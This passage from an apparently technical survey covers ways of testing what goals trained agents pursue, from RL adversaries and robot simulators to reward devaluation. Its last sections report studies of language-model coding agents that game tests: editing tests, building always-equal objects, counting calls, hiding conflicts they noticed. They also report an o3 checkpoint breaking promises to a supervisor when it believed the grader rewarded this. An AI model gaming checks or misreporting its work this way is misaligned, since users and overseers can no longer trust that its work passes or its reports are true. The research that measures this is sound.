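where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. Blocking is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. Going right is the best response to a partner who goes right, so the rule allows it. If the victim always goes left, the adversary will go right and both will score 0. The victim can learn from this. By choosing each side half the time, it would average 0.5 against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because doing as much harm as possible is already the best response to the victim.

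This condition is hard to enforce directly during training, so rational policy gradient adds another agent, called the manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns only to raise their shared reward. The manipulator anticipates the adversary's next learning step and adjusts its own play so that the updated adversary will do badly with the victim. The adversary also practises cooperating with the victim a little, so that it doesn't fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

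Lauffer and colleagues tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for serving dishes. A victim that earned 240 points with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with the rational adversary. The victim played as if both cooks would move clockwise around the kitchen. The adversary moved anticlockwise, which is just as sensible, and each then waited for the other to get out of the way.

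Another experiment used a coin-collecting game in which two agents earn a reward for picking the same colour but can't see each other's position. The table shows what three victims earned with different partners. The regret-seeking adversary is rational and looks for a way of playing that another agent does well with but the victim doesn't.

| How the victim trained | Reward in training | With an ordinary adversary | With a rational adversary | With a regret-seeking adversary |
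|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational adversaries | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against regret-seeking adversaries | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored 0 and the test didn't distinguish between them. The last column shows that a rational partner could hold the self-play victim to 0.16, so the other search, which gave it 0.96, missed a much worse case. The regret-seeking test is also easier to interpret, because another agent's success with the same partner shows that the victim could have done better.

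The formal condition does not rule out sabotage. If a partner blocks the plate dispenser for the whole game, nobody can serve anything, and every policy earns 0 with that partner. Every policy is therefore a best response to it, including one that also blocks the dispenser. The adversary's practice with the victim probably discourages such blocking because it rewards real cooperation, but a tester should still watch the games before attributing a low score to the victim.

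Even a genuine failure doesn't show what goal the victim learned. The Overcooked victim may have been trying to serve dishes while expecting its partner to move clockwise, or it may only have learned to circle the kitchen clockwise. A tester could remove the partner and start the victim where the anticlockwise route to the next ingredient is much shorter. If the victim took the short route and then served the dish, its failure with the adversary would seem to come from a mistaken expectation about its partner.

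## Changing the dynamics, in simulation and on robots

A tester who controls the simulator can change what actions do, whereas an adversarial opponent can only make legal moves. The tester might make a robot heavier, delay its commands, or let a video-game character walk through walls.

Extra weight, lower friction and delay mainly make control harder. If the CoinRun agent becomes heavier, it may need a longer run-up to clear a pit. It needs that run-up whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right, so its success or failure at the pit doesn't help distinguish the two goals. Letting the agent pass through a wall, by contrast, changes which outcome an action produces. Pressing right at the wall used to keep the agent there, but now moves it past. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop pressing right when it gets there, while one whose goal is to go right should continue.

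The boundary isn't sharp. A slightly weaker jump is a control problem on flat ground, but at a wide pit it turns a safe landing into a fall. Harder control also makes some outcomes harder to reach. If mud slows the way to a distant piece of cheese, a mouse may settle for a nearer one, and the point at which it switches is some evidence of how much it values each. This works only if the mouse knows about the mud, just as the theorems on identifying rewards from varied dynamics require the agent to know the dynamics.

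### Interpolation and extrapolation

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a standard test for changes in control difficulty. It has six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and making a one-legged robot travel 20 metres (Hopper). The default version of each task (D) fixes the physical parameters at their usual values. The random version (R) draws new values for each episode from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version (E) draws them from just outside that range. For Hopper, the values are:

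| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

The researchers trained agents on each version and tested them on all three. If DR stands for the success rate of an agent trained on D and tested on R, their three summary scores are

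$$\text{Default}=DD,\qquad \text{Interpolation}=RR,\qquad \text{Extrapolation}=(DR\cdot DE\cdot RE)^{1/3}.$$

The last score uses a geometric mean, so a single very low success rate lowers it sharply. An agent with success rates of 80%, 80% and 1% would score 19%, although its ordinary average is 54%.

The table below gives average success rates over the six tasks. A2C and PPO are ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms. EPOpt concentrates training on the hardest tenth of the sampled environments, and RL² gives the agent a memory so it can adapt to the physics it encounters.

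| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |

Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On CartPole, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 93.6% for extrapolation. On Hopper, PPO fell from 85.5% on the default version to 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation. The drops are this large partly because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. RL² did badly even on the default tasks, so its low extrapolation score is poor evidence against adaptation. It did train successfully on one task, balancing a pendulum, where A2C with RL² scored 99.8% for interpolation and 81.8% for extrapolation.

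Success here means completing a task, such as travelling 20 metres, rather than earning a certain reward. A heavier robot uses more energy, which lowers the reward in Hopper, so an agent could lose reward while walking as far as before.

None of these results shows what an agent was pursuing, because a Hopper that falls over after three metres would have fallen with almost any destination as its goal. But the method does show a tester the conditions in which an agent stays competent, and the tester should test its goals under those conditions.

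### Forces chosen by an adversary

A tester can't list every physical parameter that might differ in the real world. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat errors in the simulated physics as extra forces instead. High friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. They train an adversary to apply such forces at fixed points on the robot, such as Hopper's foot. With $\mu$ as the robot's policy and $\nu$ as the adversary's, the robot tries to maximize, and the adversary to minimize,

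$$R(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,f_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the robot's action and $f_t$ is the force. Training alternates between the two. The robot learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed robot.

In a task with a pole on a cart, if the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. If the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to go even faster to save the pole, which can take it out of bounds. A push in the other direction would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

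Pinto and colleagues also froze the finished policies and trained new adversaries against them. Policies that had practised with an adversary unsurprisingly did better than those with ordinary training, because they had met similar pushes before. They also coped better with changes in mass and friction, which is more impressive because their adversaries had only ever applied forces. Practising with an adversary did little harm to performance under normal conditions. The best Hopper policy scored 3,590, against 3,614 with ordinary training, and the best policy for a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah scored 5,444, against 5,093.

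A sufficiently strong adversary can stop any robot, so a fall means little unless the tester limits the force. Random pushes with the same limit would be a useful control. If they topple the robot about as often, the adversary hasn't found a special weakness. Even if optimized pushes topple it more often, the falls are mainly evidence about balance. A push that moves the robot off course but leaves it standing is more useful for testing goals, because the tester can then see where it heads.

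### Walking through the wall

In the permeable-wall test by Langosco and colleagues, the CoinRun agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The true rate of this behavior is therefore probably at least 97%.

This favours "go right" over "go to the wall", but less strongly than it appears from the count. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the wall and touched the coin, so it never had to stop there or turn back. It also could not reach the far side of the wall in training. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall might have overshot, failed to recognize the wall from behind, and carried on.

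A mere habit of pressing right would produce the same result. Swapping the left and right buttons wouldn't distinguish that habit from a goal of going right. An agent with that goal would have to notice the swap and change buttons, but this agent has no memory and chooses each action from the current picture, so it would keep pressing the old button and drift left whatever its goal was. A visible obstacle works better, such as the ledge that the agent can leave only by going left. The ledge would also show whether the agent can walk left, which a tester needs to know before drawing strong conclusions from its failure to return to the wall.

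### The actor and the critic

PPO, the algorithm used to train this agent, produces an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses which buttons to press. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated.

Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. The agent then kept walking, into positions with lower estimates.

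The researchers conclude that the actor learned the proxy goal "move right", while the critic learned "move to the wall". A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stay at the wall all 114 times.

But the critic's high estimate may just be a prediction that stopped being accurate when the coin moved. The critic is trained to predict reward, and in training, reaching the wall meant that 10 points were moments away. On this reading, the estimate is closer to a mistaken belief than to a goal, and the disagreement doesn't show that the agent has two competing goals.

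The critic has no influence on the frozen agent. A tester could replace the critic's estimates with random numbers and the agent would still press the same buttons. KataGo's search, however, uses value estimates to choose moves. So whether a value estimate is evidence about an agent's goal depends on whether the agent uses it to act.

The critic would matter again if training resumed. Suppose its estimate is 8 just before the wall and 5 just beyond it. Walking through the wall would then bring a drop in estimated value of about 3 with no reward to offset it, so the algorithm would make the actor less likely to pass through, at least until the critic corrected its estimates. A description of the frozen policy's goal may therefore be a poor guide to what the same agent will pursue after more training. Langosco and colleagues point out that the reverse problem is also possible, where the critic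 learns to value states correctly but the actor still learns a proxy.

### Taking an action away

Removing an action can show whether an agent is able to reach the same outcome by other means. With a frozen policy, the tester can delete the forbidden actions and rescale the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in M(s)}\pi(b\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in M(s),$$

where $M(s)$ is the set of actions still allowed in state $s$. This reveals the policy's second choice. If its second choice also leads to the usual destination, by another route, a fixed habit becomes a less likely explanation.

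In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker to choose which actions to remove. In one game, a prey tries to reach a goal square on a 5 by 5 grid while a predator tries to intercept it. The prey can move in four directions or stay put.

| Removed from the prey | Prey's average reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| "Up", everywhere | 0.71 |
| Each action with probability 0.3 | 0.04 |
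| Actions the attacker selects for each state | −0.58 |

Kujur explains the second row by saying that the prey finds another route. That may be right, but on an ordinary grid a prey that can't move up can only reach squares level with or below its start. The prey did as well as before, so its goal was presumably on one of those squares, and moving up may never have mattered much.

The prey also kept learning while actions were missing, so the learning algorithm could have caused any rerouting. Kujur's test in Leduc, a small poker game, is a better guide to frozen policies because it applied the attacker's removals to a normally trained agent only during evaluation. The agent's average result fell from 0.05 to −0.58 per hand, and to −2.65 after further training with actions missing. The further training probably hurt because the opponent was also learning and could exploit a player with fewer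 options.

Kujur's random control shows that the attacker found the decisions that mattered. In Leduc, the attacker removed actions in about 65 states, which lowered the agent's result to −2.32. Removing actions in the same number of random states lowered it only to −1.03.

These scores measure how much an agent depends on particular actions. They don't reveal its goal, because a successful attacker blocks the routes to the goal, leaving little evidence of what the agent was trying to reach. A tester interested in goals should intervene more gently, for example by blocking the first step of the agent's usual route when another route is equally short, and then record where the agent ends up.

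### A robot hand under disturbance

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a physical hand. Training began with a single value for each physical parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube. A parameter's range widened whenever the policy performed well at the edge of that range. The policy also had a memory, so it could adjust to the physics of a particular episode without any change to its weights.

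A full test on the robot required 43 successful moves, counting turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves over ten trials and completed the full sequence in two of them.

The researchers then disturbed the physical hand in ways that the policy hadn't trained for. They tied some of its fingers together, poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe, and put a rubber glove on the hand, which changed its friction and shape. They also covered the hand and cube with a blanket, which is an observation edit. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each disturbance, but the researchers didn't measure how much worse it performed.

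They did measure recovery in simulation, over 10,000 trials. Each trial asked for 50 flips of the cube, with a disturbance after the 10th and again after the 30th. Without any disturbance, the policy settled at about 4 seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than its first flip. The disturbances had different effects:

- **Erasing the policy's memory:** flips immediately became slower, then sped up again. The policy hardly ever dropped the cube.
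- **Changing the physics:** flips also slowed and then sped up, but failures were more common than after a memory reset.
- **Disabling a random joint:** failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy never quite caught up with one that had the broken joint from the start.

Erasing the policy's memory is a good control for changing the physics. In both cases the policy has to learn how the cube behaves, but after a reset its memory contains no outdated information. The extra failures after a change in physics may come from acting on outdated information, as the researchers suggest, although some of the new physics may also have been harder.

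The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials with the hardest physics would have dropped out of the average early, so a policy that learned nothing could have seemed to speed up.

Further evidence that the policy detects its physics comes from its memory. OpenAI trained small networks to predict from this memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. They did little better than guessing at the start of an episode, but their accuracy soon rose above 80%. Accuracy for the cube's mass stayed between 50% and 60%. A tester should therefore be more cautious when interpreting this policy's response to a heavier cube than its response to a larger one.

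The policy receives each target position as an input, so these tests show how well it pursues a given subgoal but don't test that subgoal against a competing one. When the hand accidentally turned the wrong face of the physical cube, the best policies usually turned it back and then went on to the original target, whereas a memorized sequence of movements would have continued from the wrong position.

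### Do simulated failures happen on the robot?

Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. Before the Rubik's cube, OpenAI tested policies on turning a plain block, with up to 50 successes per trial. One policy, trained on hand-picked ranges of physics, averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the robot. Another, trained for the same time with automatically widening ranges, averaged 40.5 and 13.3. The simulated test used the same hand-picked ranges as the first policy's training, which probably raised that policy's simulated score. Across the seven policies OpenAI ran on its current hardware, average scores in simulation and on the robot have a correlation of about 0.69.

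That figure is a Pearson correlation, where 1 means that the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. Robotics researchers also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy $i$, it takes the largest real gap in success between that policy and any policy $j$ that the simulator ranks in the wrong order with it, then averages over policies:

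$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a physical arm, using five policies, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The average correlation with the real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM.

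The same comparison shows which weaknesses were artefacts of simulation. For each policy, it scores how much harm a kind of change does:

$$I_d=\frac{S_{\text{best}}-S_d}{S_{\text{best}}-S_{\text{worst}}}.$$

Here $S_d$ is the success rate under change $d$, and the other two terms are the policy's success rates under the least and most harmful changes. The averages over policies were:

| Where | Appearance | Layout | Instruction wording | Unfamiliar objects |
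|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.473 | 1.000 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.340 | not tested |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.297 |

In SIMPLER, changes such as blur and different lighting seemed to be a serious weakness, but on the robot they were almost always the least harmful change. SIMPLER's scores are somewhat inflated because it has no test with unfamiliar objects, which would probably have been the worst case and widened the scale. That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.540 in SIMPLER against 0.008 on the robot. Unfamiliar objects, by contrast, did far less harm in VLA-Arena than on the robot.

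In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstruct real scenes from short videos. They compared four policies in six matched environments, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy in each. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the environments, and the lowest was 0.81. With only four policies, a correlation of 0.9 or more would appear in a single environment about one time in twenty even if simulated and real scores were unrelated. High correlations in all six environments are much better evidence, though the same policies appear in each.

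Jain and colleagues got this agreement after training every policy a little further on a mixture of real and simulated data. Without that step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The extra training is reasonable for choosing between policies but awkward for stress-testing a frozen one, because the policy in the simulator then differs slightly from the one on the robot.

The extra training was necessary mainly because the simulator's images differed from real ones. When the researchers combined real physics with simulated images, they found that the images caused most of the error. Similarly, an OpenAI vision network trained without varied rendering misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. When a robot policy fails after a simulated change in friction, the images may therefore be the cause. Running the policy on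 the same simulated task with normal friction is an essential control.

Some newer simulators replace explicit physics with a world model, a neural network that generates the images a robot would see after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) checked Google DeepMind's world model against more than 1,600 real trials with eight policies on five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved, so some simulated failures would not have happened on hardware. In the simulation, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something. Jain and colleagues saw similar errors in another world model, Ctrl-World, which had an MMRV of 0.22.

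Results from 2026 are better. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a public leaderboard of real-world results for eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model that also learns how attempts fail. Over 90 matched sessions, its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.41 percentage points on average.

Matching success rates don't mean that the same trials failed, or failed in the same way. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time both in simulation and on the robot, and the outcomes are otherwise unrelated, the results will differ in approximately 48% of individual trials. That may be acceptable for comparing products, but a tester who wants to know why a policy failed needs the individual trials to match. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) gives a small example. Three policies had to put a carrot on a plate, and the one that failed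 in simulation also failed on the robot. Both times it kept reaching for the carrot and failing to grasp it, which suggests a lack of skill.

When a policy reaches for the wrong object in simulation, that failure needs the same check. In the Veo simulator, a policy that had to put a pink brush in a bowl went for a familiar banana instead. Success with unfamiliar objects was also low on the robot, but clumsy grasping could explain that equally well. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the scene with a real brush and banana and record which one the arm approaches. Choromanski and colleagues repeated some of their simulated safety failures this way, using props. The physical robot also touched a person's hand while reaching for a block and closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it.

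## Changing the reward signal

As with the CoinRun agent, changing the reward has no effect on a frozen policy that never observes it. With $O$ as the observation function, $\pi$ as the policy and $T$ as the dynamics, the probability of an episode $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t O(x_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid x_t)\,T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The reward function $R$ doesn't appear. A new reward can affect behaviour in three cases:

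- The agent sees the reward, for example as a list of passed and failed tests.
- The agent learns within the episode. Its weights stay frozen, but it remembers the rewards it has received and acts on them.
- The agent trains further under the new reward, which changes its weights and so produces a different policy.

### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists have long used reward changes to test whether an animal acts to get an outcome or out of habit. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that didn't depend on the lever. They then gave some rats an aversion to the lever's food and the others an aversion to the free food. Researchers often create such an aversion by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea, as *Investigating habits* explains.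 When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting food, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

Withholding the food is essential, because a rat that pressed and got disgusting food could learn from that to stop pressing. To stop pressing without the food, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. The rats with an aversion to the free food are a matched control, because they had also acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that it was about equally strong.

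If an animal keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, psychologists call the pressing a habit. Long training should make habits more likely, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies it didn't make the animals' actions habitual.

Someone may also keep responding because the devaluation didn't work. In several experiments, people ate one of two snacks until it lost its appeal, and many kept pressing the key that earned it. They may still have wanted the snack for later. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) used money instead, making an outcome that had earned money lose it. Most of the 107 students stopped pursuing that outcome, whether they had trained for one day or three. Apparent habits were more common among students for whom the devaluation had been less effective,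 including those who had misunderstood the instructions. Testers should likewise check that the particular agent they are testing has registered the new reward before concluding that it is acting out of habit.

"Habit" here means only behaviour that does not depend on what an outcome is currently worth to the agent. The devaluation test checks for that dependence, but an agent can reliably bring about an outcome without it. The frozen CoinRun agent would fail any devaluation test, because there is no way to tell it that the coin has lost its value, yet it could still have a stable disposition to reach the right-hand end from many different starting points.

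### Changing rewards and changing routes

An agent that responds to devaluation may be planning, but it may also be using a shortcut called a successor representation. A planning agent stores where each action leads next and what reward each state gives, and works out the consequences when it has to choose. A habitual agent stores only how good each action has proved to be. With a successor representation, the agent stores a number $M(s,s')$ for each pair of states, which is how often it expects to visit $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less. If rewards depend only on the state, the formula in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* simplifies to

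$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

Suppose start A leads through B to a prize of 10, and start C leads through D to a prize of 1. After the agent has learned both routes, the tester makes one change and lets the agent begin only at B or D. If the tester swaps the prizes, C becomes the better start. An agent with a successor representation correctly prefers C, because it combines its old successor matrix $M$ with the new rewards $R$. If the tester swaps the routes, so that B now leads to the prize of 1, C is again the better start. But the agent hasn't been back to A, so its $M$ still represents A as leading to the prize of 10.

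A third change adds a large prize that makes a different action best at B. This changes only a reward, but $M$ still reflects what the agent used to do at B. The table shows what each kind of agent chooses when it returns to the start.

| Agent | What it stores | After the prizes swap | After the routes swap | After a new prize changes the best action at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Value of each action | Old choice | Old choice | Old choice |
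| Successor representation | Expected later visits to each state | New choice | Old choice | Old choice |
| Planning | Next state and reward for each action | New choice | New choice | New choice |

In one experiment, 58 people played twenty short games of this kind. They changed their preferences most after a reward swap, less after a route swap, and barely at all when nothing changed. A second experiment added the new-prize condition, which people found about as hard as the route swap even though they only had to learn about a reward. This makes it unlikely that people are just worse at learning routes than rewards. The results fit a mixture of planning and a successor representation.

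A tester could easily mistake the successor-representation pattern for a wrong goal. After the routes swap, the agent competently heads for A and gets the small prize, but only because its predictions are out of date. Swapping the prizes instead of the routes would show that the agent still pursues the larger one.

### Local change adaptation

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a version of the devaluation test for machines, called local change adaptation. The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. The test has three phases:

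1. The agent trains across the whole environment, with a reward of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward and nothing else.
3. The agent trains across the whole environment with the new rewards.

The change is local, but it should alter the agent's route from almost every square. On the 25 by 4 grid, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97, so the agent should take up to 22 extra steps to reach a reward twice as large. It should therefore go to T1 from nearly every square in the first phase and to T2 afterwards.

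During the third phase, the researchers regularly freeze the agent, start it about midway between the exits and record the fraction of episodes $f_i$ in which it reaches T2 in time. With $\Delta$ training steps between evaluations, the measure is

$$\text{regret}=\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta.$$

A regret of zero means the agent worked out its new route before it saw the rest of the environment again. The table gives regret in thousands for five agents on the grid. Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning are standard algorithms that don't learn a model of the environment.

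| Agent | Learning the new task from scratch | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Planner | 7.29 | 0 |
| Planner that learns its model ten times more slowly | 78.79 | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |

The slow planner was the worst of the five at learning from scratch, but it adapted perfectly when the reward changed. Learning speed is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will respond to such a change. MuZero, DeepMind's planning program, fell in between on a task where a weak car has to climb a hill, with a regret of 2.24 at its best setting, against 7.30 for Sarsa(λ).

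Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the measure in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They call an agent adaptive if its average return, from starting points all over the environment, gets close to the best possible in each of the first two phases. PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural-network models of their environment, both failed to adapt when tested on a simulated arm with two targets. When DreamerV2 kept its old experience, it continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared that experience, it learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

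The old experience left DreamerV2 with a wrong estimate of the reward at T1, so if it kept choosing T1, that would be weak evidence of a lasting preference for that target. A higher return can also be misleading. In a grid experiment by Wan and colleagues, Sarsa(λ) received more reward in the second phase than two planners that had failed to adapt. It still went to T1, which now gave a reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and received nothing.

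A simpler planner, adaptive linear Dyna, did adapt on the car task, but a neural-network version didn't. Later work found ways to help agents adapt. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) has the agent forget old experience only locally. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave agents separate models for different parts of the environment, which let versions of PlaNet and Dreamer adapt effectively.

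In all these experiments the agent keeps learning during the second phase, so the results describe a learning system. A copy of the agent frozen after the first phase would go to T1 regardless of the reward there.

### When the tests contradict the task

A language model with frozen weights can respond to a new reward if it can read the score. The coding agents that Ma and colleagues tested did much better on tests they could run, but the task also required them to pass those tests. A tester has to make the score and the task conflict to find out which one an agent puts first.

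*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with two existing sets of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained puzzles) and SWE-bench (real repairs to large software projects). A language model edited the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" edit changes a single expected answer, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5. A "conflicting" edit keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the function has to return both 4 and 5. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any edited task whose tests still passed with the original repair or with no repair at all.

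The agents cheated in several ways. Some edited the tests despite instructions not to. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how many times it had been called so it could return a different answer the second time.

The main instructions told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. These are the cheating rates on the 349 SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests:

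| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | not given | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | a much smaller drop |

With one-off edits, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Instructions made far more difference on LiveCodeBench, where the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate with conflicting tests from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Hiding the tests brought cheating on SWE-bench close to zero, as expected if the agents were responding to what they could see.

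Newer models differ more from one another. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. They also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models recognized the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. Neither putting the models under pressure nor warning them that a human would review their changes had an effect that survived correction for multiple testing.

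They then added one sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicts it. None of the seven models they tried cheated in any of the 280 attempts. With only 40 attempts per model, a model that still cheats up to about 7% of the time could have produced the same result.

### Why an agent follows the score

An agent that passes an impossible test may be seeking reward, resolving ambiguous instructions in a way the tester didn't intend, or repeating a habit from training.

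Ambiguity is a good explanation for much of what Ozer and Nti found. Their original instructions asked for two incompatible things, and a programmer might reasonably decide that the client cares most about acceptance. Adding one sentence about priorities removed the ambiguity, and the models stopped cheating. The instructions still said that acceptance depended on the tests, so an agent set on passing them should have kept cheating. But the ambiguity doesn't excuse the models for concealing the conflict, since they could have mentioned it under either reading of the task.

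This explanation fits the SWE-bench results less well. A one-off edit might look like an updated requirement, but no client wants a function to return two different answers for the same input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time under instructions that didn't ask them to pass the tests, although the test setup did push them toward passing by reporting failed tests after each submission and making them continue. When GPT-5 could stop and call for a human, its cheating on SWE-bench fell from 54% to 9%. An agent that cared only about passing would have ignored that option, unless it expected to get credit for using it.

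A fixed habit of making tests pass is a poor explanation for cases where a sentence of instruction or a way to stop was enough to end the cheating. It explains Claude Opus 4.1 better, since that model kept cheating even with both strict instructions and a way to stop. But a model that edits a broken test may also believe it is fixing a mistake. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed one test and added a comment explaining why the original made no sense in Python, although the edit broke an explicit instruction.

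Changing the instructions can't fully separate these explanations. An instruction to put the specification first conveys what the user wants, but it also suggests how someone will grade the work. A model trying to please the user and one trying to get a high grade would both stop cheating.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing a model's beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

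Telling the model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because capable models often suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that treat the preference as an established fact. The documents describe what graders reward but never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

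Early versions of the method changed only the belief about the grader, and this gave misleading results. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The final method therefore trains two copies of the model. One learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ while another party $D$, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's work has the feature, the measure is

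$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly showed whom each model had learned to please. On three harder sets of tasks, the gap was slightly positive even for the model trained to please users, possibly because that training hadn't fully worked.

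They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. With these preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

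This is good evidence that the later version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. A narrow habit of finishing tasks by any means would have produced similar rates in both copies. The method doesn't show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. These versions were never released to the public.

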